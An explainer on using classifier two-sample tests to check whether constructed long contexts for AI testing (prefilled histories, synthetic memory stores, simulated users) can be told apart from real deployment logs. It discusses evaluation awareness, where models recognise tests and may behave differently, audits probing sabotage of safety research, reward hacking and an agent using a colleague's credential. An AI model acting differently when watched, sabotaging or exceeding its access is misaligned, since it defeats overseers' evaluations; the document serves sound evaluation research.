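# Classifier tests for telling constructed long AI contexts from real deployment contexts

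## Constructed contexts and the classifier test

A classifier two-sample test is a statistical test of whether two collections of data differ. An analyst trains a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to tell which collection an example came from, then measures its accuracy on examples it has not seen. If the classifier does no better than chance, the test gives no evidence of a difference.

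People who test AI systems can use the method to check their own materials. Testers who want to know how a language model, called the target model, behaves after weeks of work with one person often write those weeks of history themselves. A constructed context is a conversation history, a memory store or both that testers build and give to the target model as if it had accumulated in use. A memory store is the set of notes about a user or task that a system carries from one session to the next. One collection consists of constructed contexts, and the other consists of deployment logs, which record what a model received and produced in real use.

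### Why testers build long contexts

A model's answer depends on all the text it receives, which in a system with memory includes material from earlier sessions. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of safety risks that build up in agents with memory, the memory system retrieves text r(x, ℓ) for a new request x after ℓ past interactions, and the model's answer depends on both x and r(x, ℓ). The study compares each memory system with a baseline that retrieves nothing, regardless of ℓ. A short test that asks one question in a fresh session measures only that baseline.

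Some failures appear only when ℓ is large. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes how memory can become "silently authoritative". A system stores something from a passing exchange and later retrieves it as if it were legitimate knowledge, which turns a temporary failure into a lasting one. A single session might contain the storage or the later harm, but is unlikely to contain both.

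Waiting for real histories to build up can take too long to be practical. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) built simulated users to test a mental health support chatbot. They object that live testing is expensive and slow and may expose users to a badly behaved system. *Mem-PAL* (2025), a dataset for assistants with long-term memory, gives each of its 100 synthetic users an average of 29 sessions over 9.4 months. Volunteers would need most of a year to produce comparable histories, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model.

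### Three forms of constructed context

The simplest form is a prefilled conversation history. Testers give the target model earlier turns as though they had happened, and the test starts at the next turn. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions at a natural break and had a second model continue each one towards a situation of interest. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to push some code, the agent's own credential fails, and a colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file. The history before the cut is real, but it came from sessions with Claude Code. The target models were Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so each continued from replies it had not written. *Mem-PAL* uses a synthetic history, with about 360 dialogue turns per user before the test portion.

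A synthetic memory store supplies only the notes, without the conversations. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety under contaminated memory, used a Claude model to write a pool of correct and misleading entries for each test question, and human annotators then reviewed the entries. The misleading entries are mostly accurate. For example, one might record that a user did well on a higher dose of a medicine but omit that a doctor was supervising. PersistBench, a benchmark that *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) uses to develop memory controls, also loads ready-made pools. Among other things, it tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for notes from one area of a user's life leaking into another.

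In the third form, a second model acts as a simulated user and the target model answers live, so the history grows turn by turn. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, gave some of their simulators a persona to fit the task, such as a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes who wants help managing the condition. If testers run many such sessions in a row and let the system save its own notes in between, they get both a history and a memory store. This takes more computation than pasting in text, but the target model writes its own side of the history. Testers can also combine the forms, as in Lim and Neo's audits, which begin with a prefilled history and continue with a simulated user.

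### What goes wrong when the context is unrealistic

The first danger is that the measured behaviour does not carry over to real use. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones on the same tasks, using seven ways of simulating users. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation over about seven turns, while GPT-5.2, playing a persona written for the task, wrote 2,102 words over the same number of turns. Simulated users also tended to praise more, reveal more about themselves and cause less friction, so a chatbot that copes well with them may cope less well with people. In *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) compared 21 days of real conversation with long dialogues written by language models. They found that the long generated dialogues also often lacked the range of emotion in real ones and the variation in how consistently a person keeps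 to one persona.

Zhu and colleagues directly measured how well results with simulated users carry over to real users. They compared the fault rates of 14 chatbot configurations under both conditions and calculated the correlation. It was 0.48 when GPT-4o played the user and 0.82 with a simulator that they had trained on real sessions and then refined twice to escape detection by a classifier. Simulators refined in this way gave the best predictions, but an off-the-shelf Llama model reached 0.63, which was higher than the 0.53 of their own trained simulator before refinement. With only 14 configurations, these correlations are imprecise.

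The second danger is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, which makes the result weaker evidence about real use. Much of the evidence on evaluation awareness comes from automated audits, in which one model stages a scenario for another and testers study the transcript. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues in which some models voiced suspicion in 17–21% of audits. It also cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which target models were asked to compare an audit transcript with a paired deployment transcript and rated the audit as less realistic 95% of the time. The paper treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and the prompted comparison as probably closer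 to an upper bound.

Unstated awareness is harder to observe. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applies a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to prompts from several tests of deception. The probe marked every prompt in an insider-trading test as test-like, 94% in a test of deliberate underperformance, and 37% in a set of short prompts that resemble ordinary situations. A probe can show that the information is present inside the model, but whether the model acts on it is difficult to settle. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, the score for concerning behaviour rose on three target models and fell on GPT-5.5. But the requests in the more realistic audits were also less overt and more gradual, so awareness alone cannot account for the change.

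### The test in five steps

The idea of using a classifier to compare two samples goes back to Jerome Friedman's *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing* (2003). Standard tests work well when each observation has one measurement, but they quickly lose their ability to detect differences as the number of measurements grows, because any finite sample becomes sparse. Friedman proposed pooling the two samples, labeling each observation by its origin, and training a classifier to predict the labels. The classifier gives each observation a single score, and an ordinary one-dimensional test can then compare the two sets of scores.

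Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, credit Friedman and analyse a version of the classifier test that uses the classifier's accuracy as the test statistic. Their procedure applies to contexts as follows.

1. Label each deployment log 0 and each constructed context 1, with equal numbers of both.
2. Shuffle the pool at random and split it into a training set and a held-out set that do not overlap.
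3. Train a classifier on the training set. For any context it should output a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the context is constructed.
4. Score the held-out contexts. An output above ½ counts as a guess of "constructed", and the accuracy is the share of guesses that match the labels.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance, which is 50% for balanced samples.

The split matters because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples and label them almost perfectly even when both samples come from the same source. Friedman allows an analyst to train and score on the same data only if they also retrain the classifier many times on randomly shuffled labels to see what scores arise by chance.

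Step 5 tests the null hypothesis, which assumes no difference between the distribution of deployment logs, P, and the distribution of constructed contexts, Q. If P = Q, the testers' procedure produces every kind of context exactly as often as real use does. A context then gives no information about its label, so the expected accuracy on held-out contexts is 50% whatever classifier the analyst picked. An accuracy far enough above 50% is evidence against the hypothesis. How far is enough depends on the number of held-out contexts, and the strength of the evidence is usually expressed as a p-value.

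An accuracy near 50% does not prove that P = Q, since a weak classifier or a small sample can give the same result. Rejecting P = Q can also mean little. Friedman points out that null hypotheses are seldom strictly true and that such tests will nearly always reject them given enough data. Invented histories are unlikely to match real ones exactly, so detecting a difference adds almost no information, and testers learn more from its size.

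### Total variation distance and the best possible accuracy

Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they are fully separable.

As a made-up example, suppose we can observe only whether the user ever corrects the model, which happens in 60% of deployment logs and 20% of constructed contexts. The event "a correction occurs" has probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and the event "no correction occurs" has probabilities 0.4 and 0.8. Both pairs differ by 0.4, and no other event separates the two distributions, so TV is 0.4. Corrections are a tell here, meaning a feature that helps separate the two samples because it appears more often in one of them. The best classifier labels a context "real" if it contains a correction and "constructed" if it does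 not. It is right on 60% of the real contexts and 80% of the constructed ones, which averages 70% on balanced samples.

That 70% is (1 + 0.4)/2, and the same formula holds for contexts of any complexity. Any classification rule amounts to a set A of contexts that it calls real. It is right about a real context with probability P(A), and about a constructed one with probability 1 − Q(A). With half the contexts of each kind,

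accuracy = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ (1 + P(A) − Q(A)).

Only P(A) − Q(A) depends on the rule, and its largest possible value is, by definition, TV. The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2.

The rule that reaches this maximum labels a context real whenever it is more likely to have come from real use. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, write the probability that an example x belongs to the first sample in terms of the two samples' densities, f and g. For balanced samples it is f(x) / (f(x) + g(x)), which exceeds ½ exactly where f(x) is greater than g(x). A classifier that estimated this probability perfectly and used the ½ cut-off from step 4 would reach the maximum. Trained classifiers have a lower true accuracy, although their measured accuracy on a small held-out set can exceed the maximum by chance.

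### What researchers have published

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a classifier to separate long constructed histories or constructed memory stores from deployment logs, but researchers have repeatedly trained such classifiers for single conversations with simulated users.

*ConvApparel* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, reports that a trained classifier could detect a gap between simulated and real users for every simulator it covers. Other papers use classifiers to build better simulators. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) retrains a classifier at intervals while training the simulator to fool it, and *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) scores simulated users with a classifier based on 19 features of their behaviour. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) uses a similar score but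 warns that it measures resemblance relative to the quirks of one baseline simulator, not statistical indistinguishability.

The gap also shows up without a classifier trained to tell the two apart. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares real users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, with 24 user simulators pursuing the same goals. A language model described the user's behavior in each conversation, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions into clusters and compared how real and simulated users were distributed across them. Every simulator differed from the real users much more than a second set of real users did.

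Zhu and colleagues report the results most relevant to long contexts. They trained classifiers on 1,600 real and simulated chatbot sessions and tested them on 400 more, with a prediction after every user message. Accuracy against the simulator from their first round of refinement was 52.8% after one message, 70.3% after five and 79.5% after ten. If the trend continues, a constructed history of several hundred turns will be much easier to detect than these single sessions.

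Audit transcripts are usually tested with a judge, a language model prompted, without further training, to identify the real context. Lim and Neo report a realism win rate, the share of real-constructed pairs in which the judge picks the constructed context as real. Their continued sessions scored 42%, the untouched sessions they started from scored 43% against the same comparison set, and audits built from scratch scored 29%. This is the nearest published check on a prefilled history. It shows that one judge could not tell the continued sessions from the untouched ones, but leaves open whether a trained classifier could.

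Classifiers can also tell real logs apart. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained classifiers on pairs of related public log collections, using only the users' messages, and reached 62.8% to 86.8% accuracy. Two of those collections were releases of the same WildChat project. An accuracy well above 50% therefore does not by itself show that a context is artificial.

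Memory stores have received the least attention, though real data exist. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT users requested their own records under European data protection law and donated them to researchers, who extracted 2,050 memory entries. Entries like these could serve as the real sample in a test of synthetic memory stores.

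## Assembling the real and constructed samples

The result of a classifier test depends on how the testers collected the two samples. If the deployment logs come from a different product, period or group of users than the testers had in mind, the classifier can separate the samples even when the constructed contexts are well written. A poor choice of logs can also hide flaws in the constructed contexts. For instance, logs from employees trying out a new product may resemble constructed contexts because people made up things to say in both.

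### Which deployment, and which logs are missing

Testers first have to specify the deployment that the contexts should resemble, including the product, its users and the kind of work they do. Lim and Neo took their coding sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions from 205 public code repositories. They kept only Claude Code sessions with English prompts in which the agent had written all the code, and two more filters left 716 sessions. A realism score from that pool applies to people who leave all the coding to Claude Code and is weaker evidence about developers who write half the code themselves.

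Ahlqvist and colleagues used two reference sets, one of 20 WildChat conversations and one of 20 Claude Code transcripts from research fellows working on AI safety. Using both matters because their audits simulate tools as well as users. If a judge compares an audit full of tool calls with an ordinary chatbot conversation, it may be responding to the difference between two products.

Testers rarely have every log from the deployment they chose. Some users opt out of research use, and contracts often prevent testers from using enterprise traffic. SWE-Chat covers only public repositories, so it contains no sessions on a company's private code. The missing users probably differ from the rest, so an accurate imitation of an enterprise assistant could look unrealistic when compared with consumer logs.

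OpenAI has some evidence on how well public logs stand in for private ones. It compared how often its models misbehaved on WildChat conversations with how often they misbehaved in its own production traffic. For 95% of the predictions from WildChat, the production rate was within 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 11. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so WildChat was good enough to tell common failures from rare ones. But two collections with similar failure rates can still differ in wording, topic and length, and a classifier works from the text itself.

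A deployment log may preserve the request "summarise the attached report" but not the report, although the model received both. If testers paste whole documents into their constructed contexts, the classifier can use the document text to tell the two samples apart. Testers can recover the missing files, put the same placeholder in both samples, or drop every context that depends on an attachment. Dropping those contexts is easiest, but the result then applies only to use without attachments.

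### Time window and unit

The time window should be recent enough to match the current product and long enough to contain the histories the testers want to imitate. These aims conflict. If a constructed history covers nine months, the matching logs will include replies from models the developer has since replaced, and a classifier can identify the real sample by the older models' phrasing.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) partly address this problem in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take de-identified conversations with an earlier model, keep the opening fixed, and have the new model write the next response. The assistant's earlier replies still come from the old model, and in a long history those make up nearly all of the assistant's text. Testers who need a long window can use the same old model to write the assistant's side of the constructed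 histories, or leave that side out of the comparison.

The constructed histories should also match the real logs in date. Real logs from March contain references to that month's news, prices and software versions, but histories from a generator with no instructions about dates probably won't. Testers should give each constructed history a start and end date inside the window and check that its contents fit those dates.

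Researchers also have to decide whether one example is a turn, a session or a user's whole history. Single turns are plentiful, but a classifier that receives one turn at a time cannot detect that a user mentions the same dog in every session or never changes their mind. Whole histories preserve those patterns, but each user provides only one example. For a test of constructed contexts, the natural unit is what the target model will receive when the test begins, usually the memory store and some or all of the earlier conversation.

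When samples are longer than one turn, their length can reveal which ones are constructed. Lim and Neo checked for this by cutting each audit and the real session behind it to the same number of turns. The realism win rates were then 44% and 45%, so length had little effect on their result. Testers can match lengths in a similar way, but they should also report the original lengths. If real histories are three times as long as constructed ones, the target model could also use that difference to tell them apart.

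If testers draw sessions at random, a few heavy users can supply much of the sample. Lim and Neo found that about 31 of 100 randomly drawn sessions would have come from a single repository, so they took sessions from each repository in turn, up to four from each. Their final 100 sessions covered 41 repositories. A limit like this gives light users more weight than their share of the traffic, which suits testers who care more about the range of users than about the average session.

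### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a general-purpose assistant with a memory store, and its testers want to know whether their constructed contexts resemble real ones. They collect 1,200 real contexts, one per week from each of 300 users over four weeks. Each context consists of the memory store and recent conversation history that the model received at the start of a session.

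For the constructed sample, the testers write 60 templates, each outlining a user, their circumstances and what they have been using the assistant for. A language model fills in each template 20 times with different details, which gives 1,200 constructed contexts.

The testers then split the real contexts in half by user and the constructed contexts in half by template. The training set has 600 real contexts from 150 users and 600 constructed contexts from 30 templates. The held-out set has the same number of each, from the other 150 users and the other 30 templates.

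If the testers split the contexts at random instead, nearly every user and template would appear in both halves. The classifier could learn that contexts about a particular nurse in Leeds are constructed, and correctly label the held-out contexts about her, without learning anything about how constructed contexts differ from real ones in general. Contexts from one source can be very alike. In Lim and Neo's 90 audits, differences between source sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in realism win rate, while the choice of target model accounted for 0.3%.

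### False tells from processing

In the invented example, the first classifier correctly labels 97% of the held-out contexts. The testers check which words it relies on and find that it needs only one feature, the presence of redaction marks. The company's privacy software had replaced names, addresses and phone numbers in the real logs with these marks, but nobody had run it on the constructed contexts, which still contained their made-up names.

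Long histories nearly always mention somebody's name, and 94% of the held-out real contexts contain at least one mark, while none of the constructed ones do. Classifying a context as real whenever it contains a mark is therefore correct for 94% of the real contexts and 100% of the constructed ones, for an average accuracy of 97%.

If a classifier identifies real logs by the marks that replaced names, its accuracy is not evidence about realism, because the deployed model received the actual names and the marks were added afterwards. For any difference that separates the samples, testers can check whether it was present in the text the model received. If it was not, it is an artefact of processing, and they should remove it before interpreting the accuracy.

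Redaction marks have no standard form. One dataset might use a bracketed label such as "[NAME]", another might number the people in a conversation, and a third might substitute invented names, which are much harder to spot. Testers who use a public dataset should read its documentation and search a sample of the text for repeated strings where names would normally appear. They should also check whether the marks changed between releases.

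Serialisation, the way a program turns a structured record into text, can leave equally clear traces. If the logging system writes timestamps to the millisecond and the testers' script writes them to the minute, a classifier can separate the samples on that basis alone. It can also use differences in field order, speaker role names, line endings, quotation mark style and the way each program shortens a long tool result. Some of these formatting cues reach the target model, so testers have to check each one against a raw request where they can.

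Duplicates can inflate the classifier's accuracy. An export may contain the same session twice, or a generator may write the same paragraph into hundreds of histories. If copies fall on both sides of the training split, the classifier can score well by memorizing them. Even without such overlap, a stock paragraph that recurs across templates makes constructed contexts easy to identify. This repetition is a real defect in the constructed contexts, because the target model would receive the paragraph too. Testers should remove copies that an export created, but leave the generator's repetitions in place until they have measured them.

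Filters can also make the samples differ. If the logging team removes conversations in other languages, abusive messages or failed sessions, the real sample will look tidier than real use. Lim and Neo's audits steer agents towards misbehaviour, so a judge could have identified them by the misbehaviour alone if every comparison session had been well behaved. They therefore included 10 sessions with labelled misbehaviour among the 30 in their comparison set. This makes the judge's task fairer, but because they chose the proportion, the set no longer reflects how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

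The general remedy is to pass both samples through the same pipeline:

1. Convert every context, real or constructed, to one data structure.
2. Apply the same language, length and content filters to both samples.
3. Run the same redaction software on both, with the same marks. If the real logs arrived already redacted and the original software is unavailable, use another program on the constructed contexts and convert all marks in both samples to one form.
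4. Remove exact copies left by exports.
5. Write everything out as text with the same program.

The samples can still differ after Step 3. Redaction software makes mistakes, and it may catch a common invented name such as "Emily Carter" more reliably than a nickname in a hurried real message. Real users may also mention more people than constructed users do, which would leave more redaction marks in the real sample. The testers should keep this second difference, because it comes from the contexts themselves rather than from errors in redaction.

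Cleaning can also erase real differences, so the pipeline should remove only what processing added. A pipeline that corrects spelling, removes repeated spaces and lowercases everything will erase many of the features that distinguish hurried people's writing from a language model's. The classifier's accuracy will then fall, even though the contexts that the target model receives are no more realistic.

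In the invented example, the testers scrub both samples the same way and repeat the test with their simplest classifier. It now scores 56%, or 672 correct out of 1,200. The strength of this evidence for a difference depends partly on how much the contexts from one user or template resemble each other.

### Differences of task and of environment

Once the artefacts are gone, the constructed samples can still differ from the real ones in task or environment. The constructed users may want different things from real users, which is a difference in task. If they want the same things, the surrounding text may still be unconvincing, perhaps because the tool results are too neat or the user is too patient, which is a difference in environment. The two need different fixes, so it helps to know which one the classifier is detecting.

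Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used real coding sessions to tell constructed contexts from real ones. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, and wanted to know whether models would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants. To trust the answer, they first needed to know how easily the models could recognise the simulation.

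The researchers began with records of AISI staff using Claude Code and rebuilt each session from the logged requests. A language model then summarised each session into a description of its task. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a shorter account of the same work, describes these tasks as anonymous. The researchers ran the tasks again in a simulated environment, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the results of tool calls. They built this environment on Petri, an open-source auditing program, and copied Claude Code's tools and context management after inspecting the requests it sends.

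This gave them real tasks in a real environment and the same tasks in a simulated one. A third set of transcripts came from the sabotage scenarios placed in the simulated environment. The researchers showed models one transcript from each of two sets, in random order, and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. They used eight wordings of the prompt. In a separate check, they loaded a single transcript into the model's context and asked whether it came from an evaluation.

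When the tasks matched, the best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most of the models did worse than chance. The single-transcript check also gave similar rates of "evaluation" answers for real and simulated sessions. But on the sabotage scenarios, every model still tended to pick the simulated transcript as the evaluation. They often explained that the situation was more sensitive, and the stakes higher, than in the real sessions. The new environment still helped on these scenarios, since Sonnet 4.5 judged its transcripts less test-like than those from the original Petri 74% of the time.

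Neither AISI account states in its text how many transcripts or pairs were used to calculate these percentages. With 100 independent pairs, chance alone would typically move the accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so 62% would be fairly good evidence that the model could detect something. With 30 pairs, chance would typically move it by about 9 points, and 62% would be very weak evidence.

The comparison also has an avoidable flaw. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, but each judging model produced its own simulated sessions. For the Opus model, different models therefore wrote the assistant's side of the real and simulated sessions, which may explain some of its 62%. The scores below chance are also ambiguous, because a model can be consistently wrong only if the transcripts differ, and a trained classifier could learn to reverse the answer.

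Later models did much better on a similar comparison. Ahlqvist and colleagues took 50 Claude Code transcripts from safety research fellows and used the first user message of each to start a simulated session. They cut every transcript before the second user message, then asked the target model to compare each simulation with the real session for the same task, once in each order. They tried to improve the simulations in two ways, by running the target inside a real coding program and by revising each simulated message with feedback from the target. Even with the better of these methods, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the real session as the more realistic one more than 80% of the time.

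They also compared each simulation with all 50 real sessions, whatever the task. With the revised messages, the simulations won 33% of comparisons on Sonnet 4.6 and 27% on Opus 4.8, both higher than either model's result on matched tasks. Matching the tasks therefore made the simulations easier to detect, probably because two sessions on the same task differ in fewer irrelevant ways, which makes flaws in the environment more noticeable. Testers cannot assume that skipping the matching makes the test stricter.

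Real deployment materials can narrow the gap between constructed and real environments. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the model running their audits real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In audits for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of hacking did not change significantly.

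The task gap is harder to close, because testers often want to study situations that real logs do not contain. Souly and colleagues suggest that some recognition based on the task may be unavoidable, but that it matters less if the same task would also make a model suspicious in real use, since the evaluation would still represent deployment. This argument works for tasks that come up in deployment, but it cannot yet be checked for tasks that nobody has given a deployed model.

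In a long test context, only the final request, which begins the test, has to be unusual. The weeks of history before it can consist of ordinary tasks. Testers can therefore match those tasks to the ones in the deployment logs and run the classifier on the history alone. If the classifier cannot tell the constructed histories from the real ones, that supports the realism of the history but not of the moment when the unusual request arrives.

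### When the tasks cannot be matched

When testers cannot rerun real tasks, perhaps because privacy rules prevent them from summarising the logs or because the constructed contexts already exist, they can use a conditional two-sample test instead. This test takes contexts with the same task and compares the distribution of everything else in them. An ordinary two-sample test compares whole contexts, so a different mix of tasks is enough to reject the hypothesis of no difference.

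Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, describe a version that uses a classifier. It gives each constructed context a weight,

r(X) = (how common task X is in the real sample) / (how common it is in the constructed sample).

The weights make the constructed sample count as though it had the real mix of tasks. The analyst uses them both to train the classifier and to calculate its accuracy:

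weighted accuracy = ½ (share of real contexts classified correctly) + ½ (average over constructed contexts of r(X) if classified correctly, and 0 if not).

If the weights are right and Y has the same distribution in both samples for every task, this averages 50% for any classifier.

Suppose 60% of real contexts are about coding and 40% about writing, while the constructed sample is 30% coding and 70% writing, and the contexts are otherwise indistinguishable. A classifier that calls every coding context real and every writing context constructed is right on 60% of the real sample and 70% of the constructed one, for an ordinary accuracy of 65%. Weighting the constructed writing contexts by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, reduces their contribution from 0.7 to 0.4. The weighted accuracy is then ½ (0.6 + 0.4) = 50%, the same as chance, because the classifier's advantage came entirely from the mix of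 tasks.

The method requires every task to be possible in both samples. A sabotage scenario that never occurs in the logs gets a weight of zero and drops out of the comparison, while a real task missing from the constructed sample leaves no constructed examples to weight. Conditional testing can therefore correct for an unusual mix of tasks, but it cannot assess the realism of a task that has no real counterpart.

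Lee and colleagues prove that, even with shared tasks, when X varies continuously, a test that keeps its false alarm rate at or below 5% for every possible pair of distributions can never detect any particular difference more than 5% of the time. Roughly speaking, no two contexts then have exactly the same X, so any difference in Y might be due to the small difference in X. The analyst has to assume something more, for example that similar tasks lead to similar contexts. This matters in practice because tasks are often described by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and vary continuously.

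That theorem does not apply if the tasks are sorted into a few categories, but two contexts in the category "coding" may still involve very different work. The broader the categories, the closer the conditional test is to an ordinary one.

The weights also have to be estimated from data. Lee and colleagues use separate examples for this, apart from those that train the classifier or measure its accuracy, and in their experiments they favour an 8:2 split between estimating weights and testing. The 2,400 contexts in the invented example would then be divided into 1,200 for training, 960 for estimating the weights and only 240 for measuring accuracy. Rotating examples between the last two roles recovers some of the loss. A task that is common in the logs but rare among the constructed contexts gets a very large weight, so a few contexts can dominate the result. The theory also assumes that examples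 are independent, but four contexts from the same user are not.

Testers should choose what goes into X carefully, because the test no longer counts anything in X as a difference. For example, if real users often ask for trivial things and constructed users never do, the constructed contexts are flawed, but conditioning on the task would hide the flaw. It is therefore sensible to report the ordinary accuracy next to the weighted one.

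### The real-versus-real control

The real-versus-real control runs the same test on two samples of deployment logs. It shows how far accuracy could rise above 50% without any constructed material. Two ways of dividing the logs are useful, and they measure different things.

To check the procedure, the testers randomly split the users into groups A and B, keeping each user's contexts together, and train a classifier to tell the groups apart. Because the groups are random, the classifier should score about 50% on users left out of its training data. If it repeatedly scores well above that, information has leaked, most likely because contexts from the same user ended up in both the training and held-out sets and the classifier is recognising individual users. In the invented example, each group would have 150 users and 600 contexts.

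Splitting by week measures how much real use changes. Group A has the contexts from the first two weeks and group B has those from the last two. A classifier may well be able to separate them, since the developer may have updated the model or a news story may have changed what people ask about. Suh and Chang's classifiers could separate two releases of the same WildChat project. In the invented example, each user contributes two contexts to each group, so the classifier can't separate the groups by recognizing users. The testers still have to keep all of each user's contexts together, in either the training set or the held-out set.

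Splitting by week can also exaggerate the ordinary variation. If the company changed its redaction software in the third week, the change will raise the control's accuracy, which could make flawed constructed contexts look acceptable. The logs for the control therefore need the same processing checks as the main samples.

For a fair comparison, the control should use the same classifier, settings and sample size as the main test. Splitting the 1,200 real contexts leaves only 600 in each group, and a classifier with fewer training examples usually detects fewer differences. The testers in the invented example should therefore repeat the main test with 600 real and 600 constructed contexts, selecting whole users and whole templates rather than individual contexts, and compare that result with the control.

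Lim and Neo's study shows why the extra work is worthwhile. Their audits fell short of parity, but the untouched real sessions fell short by almost as much, so constructing the audits accounted for very little of the gap.

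## Choosing what information the classifier receives

In the invented example, the classifier that scored 56% received only word counts. Its result is therefore evidence about the vocabulary of the two samples, but not about whether the sessions are in a believable order or whether the memory store agrees with the conversations.

Every classifier test has this limit. Let φ(x) stand for the features that an analyst extracts from a context x. The test compares the distributions of φ(x) in the two samples, and any event that depends only on φ(x) is also an event about x. The total variation distance between the features, TVφ, therefore cannot exceed the distance between the whole contexts, TV:

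best accuracy using the features = (1 + TVφ)/2 ≤ (1 + TV)/2.

Leaving out features can hide a difference between the samples, but cannot create one.

The distance can vary widely between features. Liu and colleagues calculated it separately for several features of their simulated users. When GPT-5.2 played a persona written for the task, the distance from real users was about 2% for the emotions it expressed and 92% for the personal information it disclosed. A classifier that received only the emotions could barely have distinguished this simulator from real users.

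### Matching the target model's input

If testers want to know whether the target model could recognise their contexts as constructed, the classifier should receive the same information as the target. With less information, the classifier can miss clues that the target detects, while extra information can let it find clues that the target never receives.

The first problem is common when testers compare only the messages. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran some of their audits inside a real coding program, so the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tool definitions and automatic reminders matched deployment. The realism win rate rose from 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6, and to no more than 3% on each of the four other target models. Some of the tells were evidently in the material around the conversation, so a classifier that received only the user's and assistant's messages could have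 missed them.

The second problem usually comes from metadata, the information a logging system stores about each message. The ChatGPT exports in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* include message identifiers, creation times, the name of the model and the status of each response. If testers leave the model name blank in their constructed contexts, a classifier can separate the samples perfectly with that one field, even if the target never receives it. A classifier that relies on metadata alone can miss flaws in the wording.

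Timestamps can make constructed contexts easy to identify, but only some systems include them in the model's input. In *REALTALK*, Lee and colleagues found that people took an average of 21 minutes to answer a message, with a median of 2.2 minutes and a maximum of nearly 28 hours. Dialogues written by language models had no comparable gaps. If the target receives the time of every message, testers need to imitate this uneven pattern. If it receives only the date of each session, the classifier should receive only the date.

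The safest method is to save the exact request sent to the target model, for both real and constructed contexts, and give the classifier that text. Many memory systems retrieve only a few entries for each request, so a classifier that receives the whole store might detect duplicate entries that the target never receives. Testers should still check the whole store if their test runs for many turns, since later requests may retrieve different entries.

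### Counts, text and embeddings

The simplest features are surface counts, such as the number of sessions, message length, the rate of spelling errors and word frequency. Testers can easily see which count separates the samples, but counts miss anything that depends on meaning or order. They can also reflect formatting differences left by processing.

A text statistic that distinguishes one generator from real users may not distinguish another. Liu and colleagues ran an automatic grammar checker over their conversations and found an error rate of 9.2 for real users and 2.1 for GPT-4o-mini playing a generic user. GPT-5.2 in the same role scored 9.9, close to the real rate. But it wrote more than four times as many words per conversation as real users did, so a classifier that received length could have detected it.

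Research on call-centre transcripts suggests other features to count. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2025), in *Why Synthetic Isn’t Real Yet*, gave a language model the summary, sequence of topics and quality assessment of real calls, and had it write matching transcripts using several methods. The real and synthetic calls covered the same business, so differences in task explain little of what they found. About 15–20% of real turns used formal language, compared with 40–50% of synthetic ones. Positive turns made up 5–6% of real calls and 15–25% of synthetic calls. Between 50% and 60% of real transcripts had a very orderly flow, compared with nearly 90% of synthetic ones. The real transcripts also contained more interruptions and changes of topic.

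The synthetic agents were also too helpful. Around 40% of real agents' turns offered no solution, while synthetic agents spent most of their turns solving the problem or explaining a process. Hesitations and false starts were among the largest gaps, appearing in 15–30% of real turns and 1–6% of synthetic ones. These occur in speech, so testers of a typed assistant should look instead for typing errors, abandoned requests and messages sent in several pieces. In *REALTALK*, people sent an average of 2.3 messages before the other person replied.

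Lee and colleagues also compared their human speakers with those in LoCoMo, a set of long dialogues written by language models. The generated speakers showed more empathy than people did, even about unpleasant subjects, and differed much less from one another. The human sample had only ten participants, who talked to each other rather than to an assistant, but the lack of variety is worth testing for. If real and constructed users have the same average on a measure but different spreads, a classifier that applies one cut-off to that measure will miss the difference. Testers can fix this by adding each context's distance from the average as another feature.

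A classifier that reads the full text can in principle use all these differences and others that nobody thought to count. But it may fail to learn a rare pattern from a few hundred long histories, and it may rely on something the testers consider irrelevant. A likely example is which model wrote the assistant's replies.

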